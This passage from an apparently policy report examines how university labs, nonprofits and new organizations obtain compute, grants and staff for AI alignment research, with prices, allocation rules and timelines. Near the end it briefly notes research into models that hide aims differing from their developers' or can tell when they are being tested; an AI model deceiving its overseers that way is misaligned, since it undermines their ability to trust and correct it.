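| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Universities, companies, public bodies and others | Closed on 17 July |

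A university group will normally start with Gateway. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff briefly review each application and award hours every two weeks. UKRI estimates that successful applicants get access about a month after applying. If good applications request more hours than are available, UKRI chooses partly by lottery and gives priority to first-time users of the machines. Unsuccessful applicants have to apply again, so the wait can be longer than a month.

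Gateway covers research on AI methods, including work on making algorithms explainable or resistant to attack. Much alignment research fits this scope, but applicants also have to explain how their project supports the government's industrial strategy or other priorities. Universities don't have to pay for part of the project themselves, a requirement that applies to much non-academic work.

An allocation of 10,000 hours over three months is enough to run four or five processors day and night. It would cover the main sparse autoencoder evaluations described earlier about 15 times, but only half of one pre-training run by Tice and colleagues. A group that has used more than 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%, but the resulting 15,000 hours would still be too few for one such run.

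The *AI open access call* offered enough compute for that kind of study. Its smallest allocation, 50,000 hours, would have covered two such runs, and its largest would have covered 70. It gave priority to AI for scientific discovery and five fields, including medical research and fusion energy. AI safety was not among the priorities, though an alignment project might have qualified under the development of new algorithms. Applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research depended on getting more. They also had to review up to five competing proposals. Projects could start from 24 August, about five weeks after the deadline.

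An earlier route for 50,000 to 150,000 hours closed in January, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. By November, the government's *AI Research Resource* page listed guidance only for Gateway and Rapid Access. A university group that needed 60,000 hours for three pre-training runs therefore had to wait for another large call or find machines elsewhere. The government plans to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, which may make large calls more frequent.

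The conditions of use also affect how a group plans its work. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which operates Isambard-AI, expects projects to spread their hours evenly, according to its *Resource management*. BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains that unused hours expire at the end of the project. Gateway projects can't postpone their start once UKRI has made the award, so a group that begins debugging its code after that will waste part of its three months. The government can pause access for projects under the large call when an urgent national need arises.

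Zenith may require some extra engineering. Code written for Nvidia processors generally runs on it unchanged, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, but users have to install their own software, and one common tool for launching training jobs works there only on a single machine. Each processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as an 80-gigabyte H100. That makes Zenith attractive for interpretability research on large models, which is often limited more by memory than by speed.

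### Grants from companies

Companies also give academics compute, some of it through the NAIRR pilot. NSF listed commitments to the pilot that included $20 million in credits for Microsoft's cloud, $24 million of computing on Nvidia's cloud, and Amazon credits for at least 20 projects. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic's contribution was for ten researchers working on climate change, so alignment groups could not use it.

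OpenAI's offer would have paid for about 380 replications of *EvalDetectBench*, or for five projects on the scale of the realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues. It might have supported many ordinary behavioural studies, but only a few ambitious ones. The companies made these commitments during the pilot, so some of the credits may already be gone.

Corporate support is fairly common in the wider field. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. Among the papers that disclosed their type of funding, 29% had corporate support and about 85% had government support. Only about 15% of papers disclosed it, so the figures for all papers could be quite different.

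Credits for a company's model pay for behavioural tests but are little help with interpretability, which needs open weights and processors. Some cloud credits can pay for those processors.

### Is compute what holds academics back?

The broadest survey on whether researchers lack compute found that academics were more concerned about a lack of people, although they often complain about compute. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed US researchers for CSET in mid-2022, drawing on a list of about 27,000 authors from leading AI journals and conferences and 3,900 people in industry. They received 410 complete responses, two-thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones.

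Ninety percent of respondents rated talent or specialized knowledge as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics spent less on compute than industry researchers, but the GPU-hours the two groups reported for their most compute-intensive projects did not differ significantly.

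In the same survey, however, three-quarters of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, and the academics who used the most compute were the most worried group. So compute was a serious constraint for some researchers, though not the main one for most.

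Hao and colleagues identified 5,889 papers on foundation models among those that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 authors. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The number didn't differ significantly between academic and industrial papers, but pre-training papers used significantly more than others. Citations rose more clearly with total processing power than with the number of GPUs.

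The study's web page, *Chasing Compute* by Hao, Huang and colleagues, reports a correlation between more compute and acceptance, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers, and the comparison used 613 rejected or withdrawn submissions. These used fewer GPUs on average than accepted papers, but Hao and colleagues call the two distributions "very similar". The GPU data are also patchy, since only about one paper in six stated how many it used, and 46% of surveyed authors whose papers gave a figure said they had used more.

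Selection could explain both sets of results, because researchers choose projects they have the machines to finish. Suppose a university group has six ideas that need four processors each and four ideas that need 64 each, and it carries out only the first six. If a survey asks what mattered most to those projects, the members will probably mention skilled people, and their papers will show a median of four processors. The other four ideas will appear in neither the survey nor the papers, unless the members remember them as projects they rejected for lack of compute.

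One respondent to the CSET survey described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Gelles and colleagues also suggest that self-selection may explain why heavy users of compute worry most. Differences in topic between industry and academia are consistent with this. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), prominent industry papers on language often dealt with the engineering of large training runs, which top academic papers mostly didn't cover. But some academics probably just prefer other questions.

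Selection can also happen later. Researchers who need thousands of processors may move to companies, leaving those with smaller needs in universities. Companies may not publish their largest runs, which would make published industrial work look more like academic work. A well-equipped group also often has a stronger reputation and more experienced authors, so its papers might be accepted more often even if the extra processors didn't improve them. A correlation between processors and acceptance can't separate these effects.

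### How far these findings apply to alignment research in 2026

Both studies predate current models. Foundation models were still a small part of academic AI when CSET ran its survey. Their share of accepted papers at the eight conferences Hao and colleagues studied rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Many of the CSET respondents worked on vision or robotics, and hardly any can have been doing what an alignment group does now, so their answers are weak evidence about such a group's needs.

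The median of four GPUs is more relevant, because it comes from research on language models and is close to the one to three that interpretability on small models and fine-tuning with adapters typically need. A campus cluster or a Gateway allocation is usually enough for that work, and a funder will probably achieve more by paying for another engineer than for more machines. The length of a Gateway allocation may be a bigger problem, because the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days, about a month longer than the allocation.

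Neither study's result applies well to research on the largest open-weight models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes. They would fill ten 80-gigabyte processors, which is more than King's allows one user. A group can compress the model to half that size, but must then show that compression hasn't changed the behaviour it is studying. One Zenith machine, with eight processors and about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, could hold the uncompressed model comfortably.

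Compute is the constraint for pre-training, since even a talented group can't do 60,000 GPU-hours of training with an allocation of 10,000. Behavioural tests of companies' models are limited by money for model access, so a free campus cluster doesn't help. A funder should therefore ask which experiments a group left out of its proposal because it couldn't run them. The answer would reveal more about the missing projects than asking whether the group has enough compute for the ones it proposed.

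When Gelles and colleagues asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. People whose needs change during a project can reasonably prefer flexible money. But a university may take part of that money for overhead, and how much it takes depends on whether the group buys or rents its processors.

### How overhead changes the price of compute

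Many negotiated overhead rates apply to rented cloud time, which is a service, but not to servers, which count as equipment. At an illustrative rate of 55%, $100,000 of cloud time costs the grant $155,000, while a $100,000 server costs it $100,000. Access to a company's model is also a service, so overhead normally applies to it too. A single graphics card may not be exempt, because it can be too cheap to count as equipment.

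The difference disappears when the funder's rate applies to all direct costs, including equipment, as Coefficient Giving's 10% rate does. It also disappears when overhead depends only on labour costs, as under The Alignment Project's 20% option.

| Rule | Cost to the grant of a $100,000 server | Cost to the grant of $100,000 of cloud time |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rate of 55%, equipment exempt | $100,000 | $155,000 |
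| Harvard FAS's 15% minimum for foundations, equipment exempt | $100,000 | $115,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's 10% for universities | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| The Alignment Project's 20% of labour costs | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A university can remove the difference by exempting cloud services from its overhead rate. A funder should ask the research office whether it does this before approving a large cloud budget, since at a 55% rate the overhead on $100,000 of cloud time is $55,000.

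The exemption strengthens an already good case for buying. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at just under $200,000, and the price of reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. Renting would therefore cost about $130,000 a year, and buying would pay for itself in about 18 months. With 55% overhead on the rent and none on the purchase, renting would cost about $201,500 a year, and buying would pay for itself in about a year. Under Coefficient Giving's rule, overhead raises both prices by the same proportion, so buying would again take about 18 months to pay for itself.

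This comparison overstates the case for buying because it leaves out electricity, cooling and the staff who keep the server running. A university usually pays for these through overhead, so exempting the server from overhead moves part of its cost onto the university's shared budget. The comparison also assumes that the group keeps the machine busy. A lab that needs eight processors for two months could rent them at the reserved price for about $34,000, including 55% overhead. Short rentals often cost more per hour than a five-year reservation, but the price would have to be about six times as high before buying a $200,000 server made sense for that project alone.

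## How nonprofits and new organizations get compute

A group outside a university usually has no campus cluster, so it has to pay for compute or get it donated. Some national facilities accept nonprofits and companies, but most groups rent processors by the hour, reserve them for months, buy a server, or pay to use a company's models. These options differ in price, upfront cash, length of commitment, and how much engineering the group has to do itself.

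### Renting by the hour

With on-demand rental, a team starts a machine and pays by the hour while it runs. Sellers include large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and "neoclouds", whose main business is renting out GPUs. A small team can usually start with a payment card and no credit history, though sellers often limit how many processors a new account can use. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour for an H100 and $1.94 for an A100.

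At those prices, a lot of alignment research is cheap to run. The 500 to 650 H100-hours for the sparse autoencoder evaluations described earlier would cost about $2,000 to $2,550, and the 180 to 220 A100-hours for the adapter project would cost about $350 to $430. But one pre-training run of 20,000 H100-hours would cost about $78,000.

The same processor costs much more from some sellers than from others. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) is a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, since updated with sellers' own price lists from 10 October 2026. For eight-GPU machines, it lists each H100 at $3.99 an hour from Lambda, a neocloud, $6.88 from Amazon and $12.29 from Microsoft. Runpod offers a slower version of the H100 for $1.99 an hour on its community service, which differs from its standard service. A team that handles confidential data should find out who runs the machines before it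 takes the cheapest offer.

Teams can also rent spare capacity, called spot capacity, which the seller may take back at short notice. Sarı found that spot capacity typically costs 46% less than on-demand rental for the group of processors that includes the H100. It suits jobs that save their progress often, but the team has to write code that can restart cleanly after an interruption.

Finding an available GPU can be harder than paying for one. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges some rentals, reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in spring 2026. Sellers seldom change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage the advertised price can look reasonable while nothing is available. By early November, Sarı could confirm that 30% of H100 listings were available. The status of many others was unknown, so the true share may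 be higher.

### Reserved contracts

Under a reserved contract, the team pays for a fixed number of processors for a fixed period, whether it uses them or not. Reserved contracts account for most of the spending in the rental market, and large neoclouds prefer terms of at least a year. Contracts of that length typically require 25% of the price in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

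The seller also has to believe that the customer will pay the other 75%. An established nonprofit can show several years of accounts and some reserves. A new organization may have only a grant letter, so the seller may want a larger deposit or prefer another customer. SemiAnalysis found that demand was so strong in early 2026 that sellers could ask for larger deposits and choose their customers and contract dates.

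A new organization whose founder can approve transfers herself can pay for compute faster than a university purchasing office, provided its grant has arrived. Speed matters because some sellers want payment within four days, while a business customer takes at least seven to process an invoice, according to *Tarifs des GPU*, a video from the cloud company Akamai.

A buyer that pays in advance takes some risk that the seller will fail. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* cites an estimate from the data firm Credit Benchmark that a neocloud has a 4.8% chance of defaulting on its debts within a year. The analysts Kulp interviewed expected the machines to keep running under new owners, perhaps at new prices. A customer that lost its machines would have trouble replacing them while capacity is scarce, and a small nonprofit might wait a long time to get a deposit back.

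### Eight H100s for a year

A machine with eight H100s is commonly rented and is a reasonable size for a small technical team. Running it for a year uses 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours. SemiAnalysis put the one-year contract price at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, so the cost of a one-year contract for the machine rose from about $119,000 to $165,000 in five months.

The latest one-year range that SemiAnalysis has made public, for April 2026, was $2.10 to $2.70. Other measures suggest that prices rose further after April. Sarı's median for reserved H100s in November was $3.26, although this combines contracts of different lengths. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a lower figure, $2.74, from an index of completed rentals at neoclouds in mid-October, compared with a median advertised on-demand price of $3.53.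 The index gives more weight to sellers' higher-volume rentals, so it may understate what a small customer pays.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had also agreed to higher prices, up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia benefits if people believe its older chips hold their value, but the price indexes also show increases.

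| Price basis | Per GPU-hour | Eight H100s for a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $119,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $165,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $192,000 | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised reserved price, November 2026 | $3.26 | $228,000 | Sarı |
| Median advertised on-demand price, November 2026 | $3.92 | $275,000 | Sarı |
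| Amazon on demand, October 2026 | $6.88 | $482,000 | IntuitionLabs |

In March, employing a researcher at $200,000 a year cost more than the machine, but it probably costs less now. A small group planning a one-year contract in late 2026 should budget about $3.26 per GPU-hour and try to negotiate a lower price. With a 25% deposit, it would pay about $57,000 upfront and about $14,000 a month if the seller spreads the rest evenly over the year.

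These changes can make a grant budget out of date between the application and the award. A team that asked for $165,000 in March could buy about 50,500 GPU-hours at $3.26, which would run the machine for less than nine months. On Ornn, a platform for trading compute, the H100 rate rose 22% in the month to 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). From January to October, Ornn's H100 price rose 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A funder could approve the number of GPU-hours and let the dollar amount vary within a limit.

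A long contract can also lock in a high price. The rental price of the B300, a newer Nvidia processor, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Asian data centres were offering American customers capacity that they could no longer rent to Chinese ones because of new US export rules. If this extra capacity also lowers H100 prices, a team on a three-month contract will benefit sooner than one that has just signed for a year.

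Reserving makes financial sense only if the team keeps the machine busy. A reservation is cheaper than on-demand rental when

*u* > *R* ÷ *D*

where *u* is the share of hours in which the team would use the machine, *R* is the reserved price and *D* is the on-demand price. At Sarı's medians, the threshold is 83%. A team that needed eight processors half the time would pay about $137,000 on demand and $228,000 for the reservation. The two medians come from different sets of sellers, so a team should redo the calculation with quotes from one seller. It may still decide to reserve, because a cheaper on-demand machine is no use if somebody else has it in the week before a deadline.

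### Buying a server

An eight-GPU H100 server costs $200,000 to $320,000 and takes 6 to 12 months to arrive, according to GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026). Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single card at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, so eight would cost $200,000 to $280,000 without the server. Both companies rent out GPUs and have a reason to make buying look slow and expensive, so a quote from a server manufacturer would be a useful check.

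Few offices can power and cool such a machine, so its owner normally rents space in a data centre. If the server costs $260,000 and the space $30,000 a year, buying pays for itself in about 16 months compared with renting at $3.26 per GPU-hour, though the owner also has to handle repairs. Sixteen months is too long for a new organization with a single one-year grant, especially if the server takes half that year to arrive. An established nonprofit with several years of funding has a better case for buying, and owning the server protects it from further rises in GPU rental prices. It could also sell the server later.

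### Paying for a company's models

Testing a model's behaviour through an AI company's interface requires the least commitment. The team pays per token, a small piece of text, usually by card or with prepaid credits. AI companies often limit how quickly a new account can send requests and raise the limit as the account spends more, so a team planning a large study benefits from opening its account early.

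Token prices have fallen while GPU rents have risen. Kress said token prices were down nearly 60% since May, Observer reported. If prices for the models in *EvalDetectBench* had fallen as much as the average, the $2,627 replication would now cost about $1,050. But an average can fall because new, cheaper models appear, and a team that wants to test a particular model has to pay that model's price.

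The engineering for this kind of work is mostly ordinary programming. A mistake can still be expensive, as it was for Ahlqvist and colleagues, but setting a spending limit on the account is an easy precaution.

### Can a new organization simply buy its compute?

Founders of new organizations can spend money without going through a campus purchasing process, which matters a good deal for small purchases. A founder can rent one H100 the day she decides she needs it, if a seller has one free, and can pay for an entire interpretability study before a university has approved a new supplier.

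The advantage shrinks for larger purchases. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s to rent, because half the sellers it asked had none left. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single eight-GPU machines. Buyers at this scale compete with AI companies, and a small charity can offer sellers little besides payment in advance.

A new organization that wants to run three pre-training experiments of 20,000 H100-hours each would need more than ten months on eight GPUs, or 39 days on 64 if the larger system is just as efficient. Lambda lists clusters of 16 or more H100s at $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour for terms of two weeks to a year, according to IntuitionLabs. Renting 64 of them for six weeks would cost between $357,000 and $397,000, compared with $228,000 for the eight-GPU machine for a year. The faster option therefore costs at least $129,000 more, and it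 requires an engineer who can train a model across eight machines.

Many alignment researchers can manage one rented machine themselves. The work gets harder when a job has to run across several machines, or when the cheapest rental is bare hardware. Akamai, which sells a fuller service, warns that such rentals leave monitoring, software tools and management to the customer. Sellers also differ in how quickly they replace faulty hardware, and slow replacement can leave a customer without a machine for weeks. Paying an engineer to handle this work adds to the cost of compute, and in a three-person team without an engineer, the researchers have to do it themselves, which leaves them less time for research.

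### How established nonprofits spread the cost

An established nonprofit can share an engineer and a reservation among several teams. If three teams each needed 20,000 H100-hours a year and rented separately on demand at $3.92 an hour, they would pay $235,200 in total. One shared eight-GPU reservation at $3.26 an hour per GPU would provide 70,080 hours for about $228,500, a saving of only 3%. If the nonprofit's size and record got it a price of $2.74, the total would fall to about $192,000, a saving of 18%.

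The price advantage therefore depends on how well the nonprofit can negotiate. Sharing more reliably saves staff time, since one engineer can maintain the same software for all three teams, and improves access, since the machine is always there. The teams do have to agree on who goes first, because when all three are preparing papers for the same conference, they will want the processors in the same two weeks.

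Alignment nonprofits rarely publish their compute budgets. The US tax return has a line for information technology, which includes rented processors and model access as well as software and other items. FAR.AI reported $1.92 million on that line in 2024, which was 22% of its total spending, or about $87,000 for each person on its payroll during the year.

One-year H100 contracts cost around $2.30 per GPU-hour in mid-2024, according to SemiAnalysis' price history, so FAR.AI's $1.92 million would have paid for at most 95 processors running all year. At $3.26 per GPU-hour, it would pay for 67. FAR.AI surely spent some of the money on other things, but even half of 95 is far more than the four processors that a typical academic could use for one experiment in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. A small new organization would have to spend most of its first grant to match FAR.AI.

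### Compute that any host can apply for

Some funders and companies give compute to researchers regardless of what kind of organization hosts them. The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its grants can come with credits for cloud computing and for companies' models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. When the call opened, Amazon was contributing up to £5 million in cloud credits, Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*.

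If 60 projects had shared the full £5 million equally, each would have received about £83,000. Assuming $1.30 to the pound, that would buy about 15,700 H100-hours at Amazon's on-demand price, which is less than two H100s running continuously for a year. The actual awards were presumably uneven, since a theory project needs almost no compute and a training project could use several times the average.

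Such credits are worth less than the same sum in cash to a team that could rent compute elsewhere. In cash, the £83,000 would buy about 27,000 H100-hours at Lambda's price. But no money passes through the host's accounts, so a university may have nothing to charge overhead on.

The Alignment Project is closed to applications, and the Institute considers a similar program unlikely in 2026. The Institute expects to run more academic grant programs, but a nonprofit would need to check whether it is eligible.

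The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a shared cluster of 256 A100s for safety research. Renting that many for a year at Sarı's November median would cost more than $4 million. Approved projects use the cluster for free with no limit on GPU-hours, and the lead researcher can initially add four collaborators, according to the center's rules. Each job can run for up to 48 hours, or longer if staff agree. Projects get access for one or two periods of about four months, with reviews in February, June and October. The queue is longest before major conference deadlines. Research that improves safety only by making models more capable in general doesn't qualify.

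Most outside groups can no longer count on access to the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. By April 2025 the center had stopped taking general applications and was giving professors priority because capacity was limited, according to its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. In September 2025 its *Compute Cluster* page limited new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. Its *Getting Started* guide now tells users to have their lead researcher contact an administrator, but doesn't give eligibility rules. It makes sense for a new organization to ask for access if it has a Schmidt Sciences grant, and to budget for paid compute otherwise.

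OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programs that give model credits directly to researchers. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 at a time, which would cover six behavioural studies the size of the $160 one by Leonesi and colleagues, but less than half of the original cost of replicating *EvalDetectBench*. Credits on this scale are useful for a pilot study that helps a new team win its first grant, but they are too small to affect a funder's choice of host.

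### Access to unreleased models

Some alignment research needs access that a team can't get by spending more on compute. The team might want to test a model before its release, compare a model with a version that has had no safety training, or look inside a model whose weights are private. In each case, the company that developed the model has to agree to give access.

The company will usually want to know who the researchers are, how they will protect the model and what they plan to publish. The UK AI Security Institute says it offers its staff "priority access to top models", and METR has tested some companies' models before release with those companies' agreement. Both have specialist staff and a record of handling confidential material. A new organization has no such record, although its founders may have worked for or with the company before.

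Many universities object to contracts that let an outside party block publication, and their lawyers may take months to settle the terms. An established nonprofit can accept confidentiality more easily, but it then has to decide how much control over its findings to give the company it is studying.

Most of the studies described so far used open-weight models or models sold to the public, so they didn't depend on such an agreement. When a proposal depends on one, the funder should ask to see the company's written commitment before paying for staff or processors.

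## Time from application to first results

Between applying for a grant and publishing a first result, a team waits for the funder's decision and then for the money, hires people, gets access to compute, does the research and writes it up. The host organization has little influence over how quickly the funder decides or how hard the research is. It has more influence over how quickly the team receives the money, hires people and gets compute, and over whether these steps can overlap.

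### Which stages can overlap

Payment, hiring and arranging compute can all go on together. The research can then start when the slowest of the three finishes, so that

time to first result = *D* + max(*P*, *H*, *C*) + *W*

Here *D* is the time from application to the funding decision, *P*, *H* and *C* are the times for payment, hiring and compute access, and *W* is the time for research and writing. Suppose payment takes three weeks, hiring ten and compute access four. A team that does these in sequence starts its research 17 weeks after the decision, and a team that starts all three at once begins after ten. Faster payment wouldn't help the second team, because hiring would still take ten weeks.

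A host with reserves can overlap the stages fully, because it can advertise a job and promise the salary before the grant arrives. The risk is small with some funders. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* reports that more than 99.5% of the funder's conditionally approved grants were later funded. A new organization without reserves can still hold interviews, but a good candidate may not want to leave a job for a salary that depends on a grant that hasn't arrived.

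Time-limited compute allocations on a national facility, such as the UK's three-month Gateway allocations, may start before a new team has hired anyone to use them. The team should therefore time its compute application to match its hiring.

If the researchers already work for the host and have machines to use, *H* and *C* are both zero. The researchers can start before the payment arrives if someone else pays their salaries until then.

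### Coefficient Giving's decisions and payments

Coefficient Giving usually starts with a conversation, and then an investigator makes a short case for the grant to senior staff. Proposals from an open call may skip this step. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Senior staff then decide, often within one or two weeks, whether to approve the grant conditionally. If they do, the grants team collects the details it needs, and a partner organization, such as one that manages donor-advised funds, does the legal checks and pays the grant.

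The next table gives the median time for this last stage. The 2023 figures come from an older version of the page, by Open Philanthropy, and the 2024 figures are the latest on the current version.

| Grantee | Median days to payment, 2023 | Median days to payment, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US nonprofits, except universities | 25 | 22 |
| US universities | 52 (all universities) | 50 |
| International nonprofits, except universities | 47 (all international grantees) | 40 |
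| International universities | No separate figure | 76 |
| Individuals | 23 | 22 |

Payment times for US nonprofits and individuals hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. The other rows are harder to compare because the 2023 figures don't list international universities, the slowest group in 2024, separately.

The current page is slightly inconsistent about when timing starts. The table heading gives formal approval, but the text gives "Stage 3", which is conditional approval in the current list of stages. Stage 3 was formal approval in the older version, so the text is probably left over from that. For most grants, the difference would be a week or two at most.

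The stages add up to roughly two to four months from the start of an investigation to payment for a US nonprofit, three to five for a US university and four to six for a university elsewhere. The length of the investigation affects the total more than the host does. An investigation that takes three months instead of one adds about 60 days, while applying through a US university instead of a US nonprofit adds 28.

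Much of that 28-day difference seems to come from paperwork on the university's side. Open Philanthropy estimated that the questions for a simple grant took a grantee about an hour to answer and could be finished within a week. Universities and international grantees could take a few weeks to confirm the details. Open Philanthropy also warned that especially complicated grants could spend three to six months or more at this stage, which the medians don't show. A new organization without tax-exempt status is more likely than most nonprofits to face such a delay because of the extra checks described earlier.

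Founders who can't wait for those checks could apply for grants as individuals. The median time for individuals was also 22 days in 2024, so one founder could begin research while the others set up the organization. This works best for projects that don't need to hire anyone yet.

A university adds its own steps before and after the funder's review. The University of Kentucky's *Sponsored Project Services Lead Times Guide* allows 15 to 20 business days to prepare and submit a simple proposal, and 20 to 30 for one with complications such as a subgrant. Once notice of an award arrives, the university typically takes 8 to 18 business days to set up an account. Staff check conflict-of-interest forms, compare the award with the original proposal and look for restrictions on spending. For most awards, the professor can start spending when the account is ready.

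These are one university's estimates, and they assume complete paperwork. A professor who hears about a call for proposals early can prepare the proposal without losing any time. Setting up the account is harder to speed up, though the university may be able to do it while the payment is on its way. In a small nonprofit, the director can often approve a proposal the day she finishes it, and the bookkeeper can add a new grant to the accounts in about an hour.

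### The Alignment Project's first round

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a full timetable for the project's first round. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from a researcher assigned by AISI.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Call opened | 30 July 2025 |
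| Deadline for expressions of interest | 10 September 2025 |
| Planned date for the shortlist | 17 September 2025 |
| Planned deadline for full proposals | 15 October 2025 |
| Planned dates for funding decisions | 5–19 November 2025 |
| Public announcement of the first awards | 19 February 2026 |

On this plan, applicants would hear back 8 to 10 weeks after the first deadline. They would then have two weeks to sign an agreement once they received it, and another two to hold a first project meeting, so most projects could have started by mid-December. The announcement came in February, more than five months after the first deadline, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

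Applicants may have heard before the announcement date. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reported the institute's award nine days earlier. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (draganover and Robertson, 2026) suggests that Arcadia Impact, a London charity that also won a grant, started building its team around the beginning of February. If these two were typical, projects began about two months later than the timetable implied.

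The number of applicants may explain part of the delay. The timetable allowed one week to assess the expressions of interest, but more than 800 arrived, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 8% of applicants and about 59% of those shortlisted.

A team that fails in one round may wait a long time for another. In February, the government expected to open a second round in the summer, but the fund is still closed. A group that waited for it has lost several months. Coefficient Giving's investigations don't depend on fixed rounds in the same way, so a team with a choice of funders probably shouldn't wait for a round with no date.

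The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional circumstances. A team that costs £60,000 a month would need at least that much from its host before the first payment, and about £120,000 if reporting and payment took another month. An established nonprofit or a university can usually cover this from reserves. A new organization might have to raise the money from a second funder or start with fewer people.

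According to UK AISI, applicants to another of its grant schemes should get a first answer in two to four weeks, typically have two weeks to develop the full proposal, and should get a decision within four more weeks. That would be ten weeks at most, but this scheme also pays in arrears.

Some founders avoid the wait for grants by looking for investors. Luthien, a young nonprofit, gave slow grant cycles as one reason for becoming a public benefit corporation. It was also still waiting for a decision on its US tax status and had joined a start-up program that requires a for-profit structure.

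### Recruiting students, postdocs and staff

The slowest way to add a researcher is to admit a new doctoral student. US computer science departments usually take applications once a year, around December, for students who start the following August or September. A professor who wins a grant in November can recruit from that December's applicants and have a student ten months after the award. If she wins it in January, she has to wait for the next December's applicants, and the student arrives 20 months after the award. Students also take courses in their first year, which could delay a first result further.

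The delay is often shorter in practice. A department may guarantee its students' funding, which lets a professor admit a student before getting a grant for the work. She may also find a current student in the department who wants to change projects.

A university can hire a postdoctoral researcher at any time of year, but many candidates are finishing a PhD and can't leave until the summer. If the university needs a month each to approve the post, advertise it and choose someone, and the candidate needs three more months to finish a thesis and move, the lab waits six months. A candidate from abroad may also need a visa.

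Nonprofits can move faster. Arcadia Impact's *Operations Associate*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, set a deadline of 8 April, with offers expected by mid-May and a start in mid-June. The process included an interview and a work task that took about a day. Hiring would therefore take about ten weeks from the deadline to the first day of work, not counting advertising time. This was an entry-level operations job, and a senior researcher with a long notice period could easily take twice as long. Some groups don't use fixed hiring rounds. Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, has taken applications from researchers on a rolling basis.

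A new organization can use the same hiring process as an established nonprofit, but founders who are still waiting for a grant can't tell candidates how long the money will last.

A lab that already has students can begin at once. The students have desks, accounts on the university's machines and code from earlier projects, and a department or an older grant covers their stipends until the new money arrives. The supervisor also knows what each of them can do. At the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, three established research leaders share one Alignment Project grant. It pays for five researchers to work full-time for two years, mainly on whether AI models can tell that they are being tested. If the five were already working there, the project could start as soon as the institute had signed the agreement.

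But this speed comes from reassigning people from other projects. The field gains a researcher if a student leaves a project on image recognition to work on alignment, but if she was already working on alignment, the grant mostly just changes her topic. A student also has a thesis to finish, which limits how often she can switch projects when her supervisor wins a grant. Established nonprofits can reassign staff in the same way, with the same drawback. A funder that wants more people working on alignment will have to wait for recruitment wherever it places the grant.

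Existing labs can also look faster than they are. A paper that appears two months after an award probably reports work that someone else paid for. To measure the effect of the grant, the funder would need to know what the lab had already done when it applied.

### Apollo Research's first year

Apollo Research launched on 29 May 2023, and its start shows how quickly a new organization can produce a result in good conditions. Its main concern was deception by AI models, especially by models that appear to share their developers' aims while hiding different ones. It announced eight starting members, one of whom would join a few months later. Another has since left. Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor.

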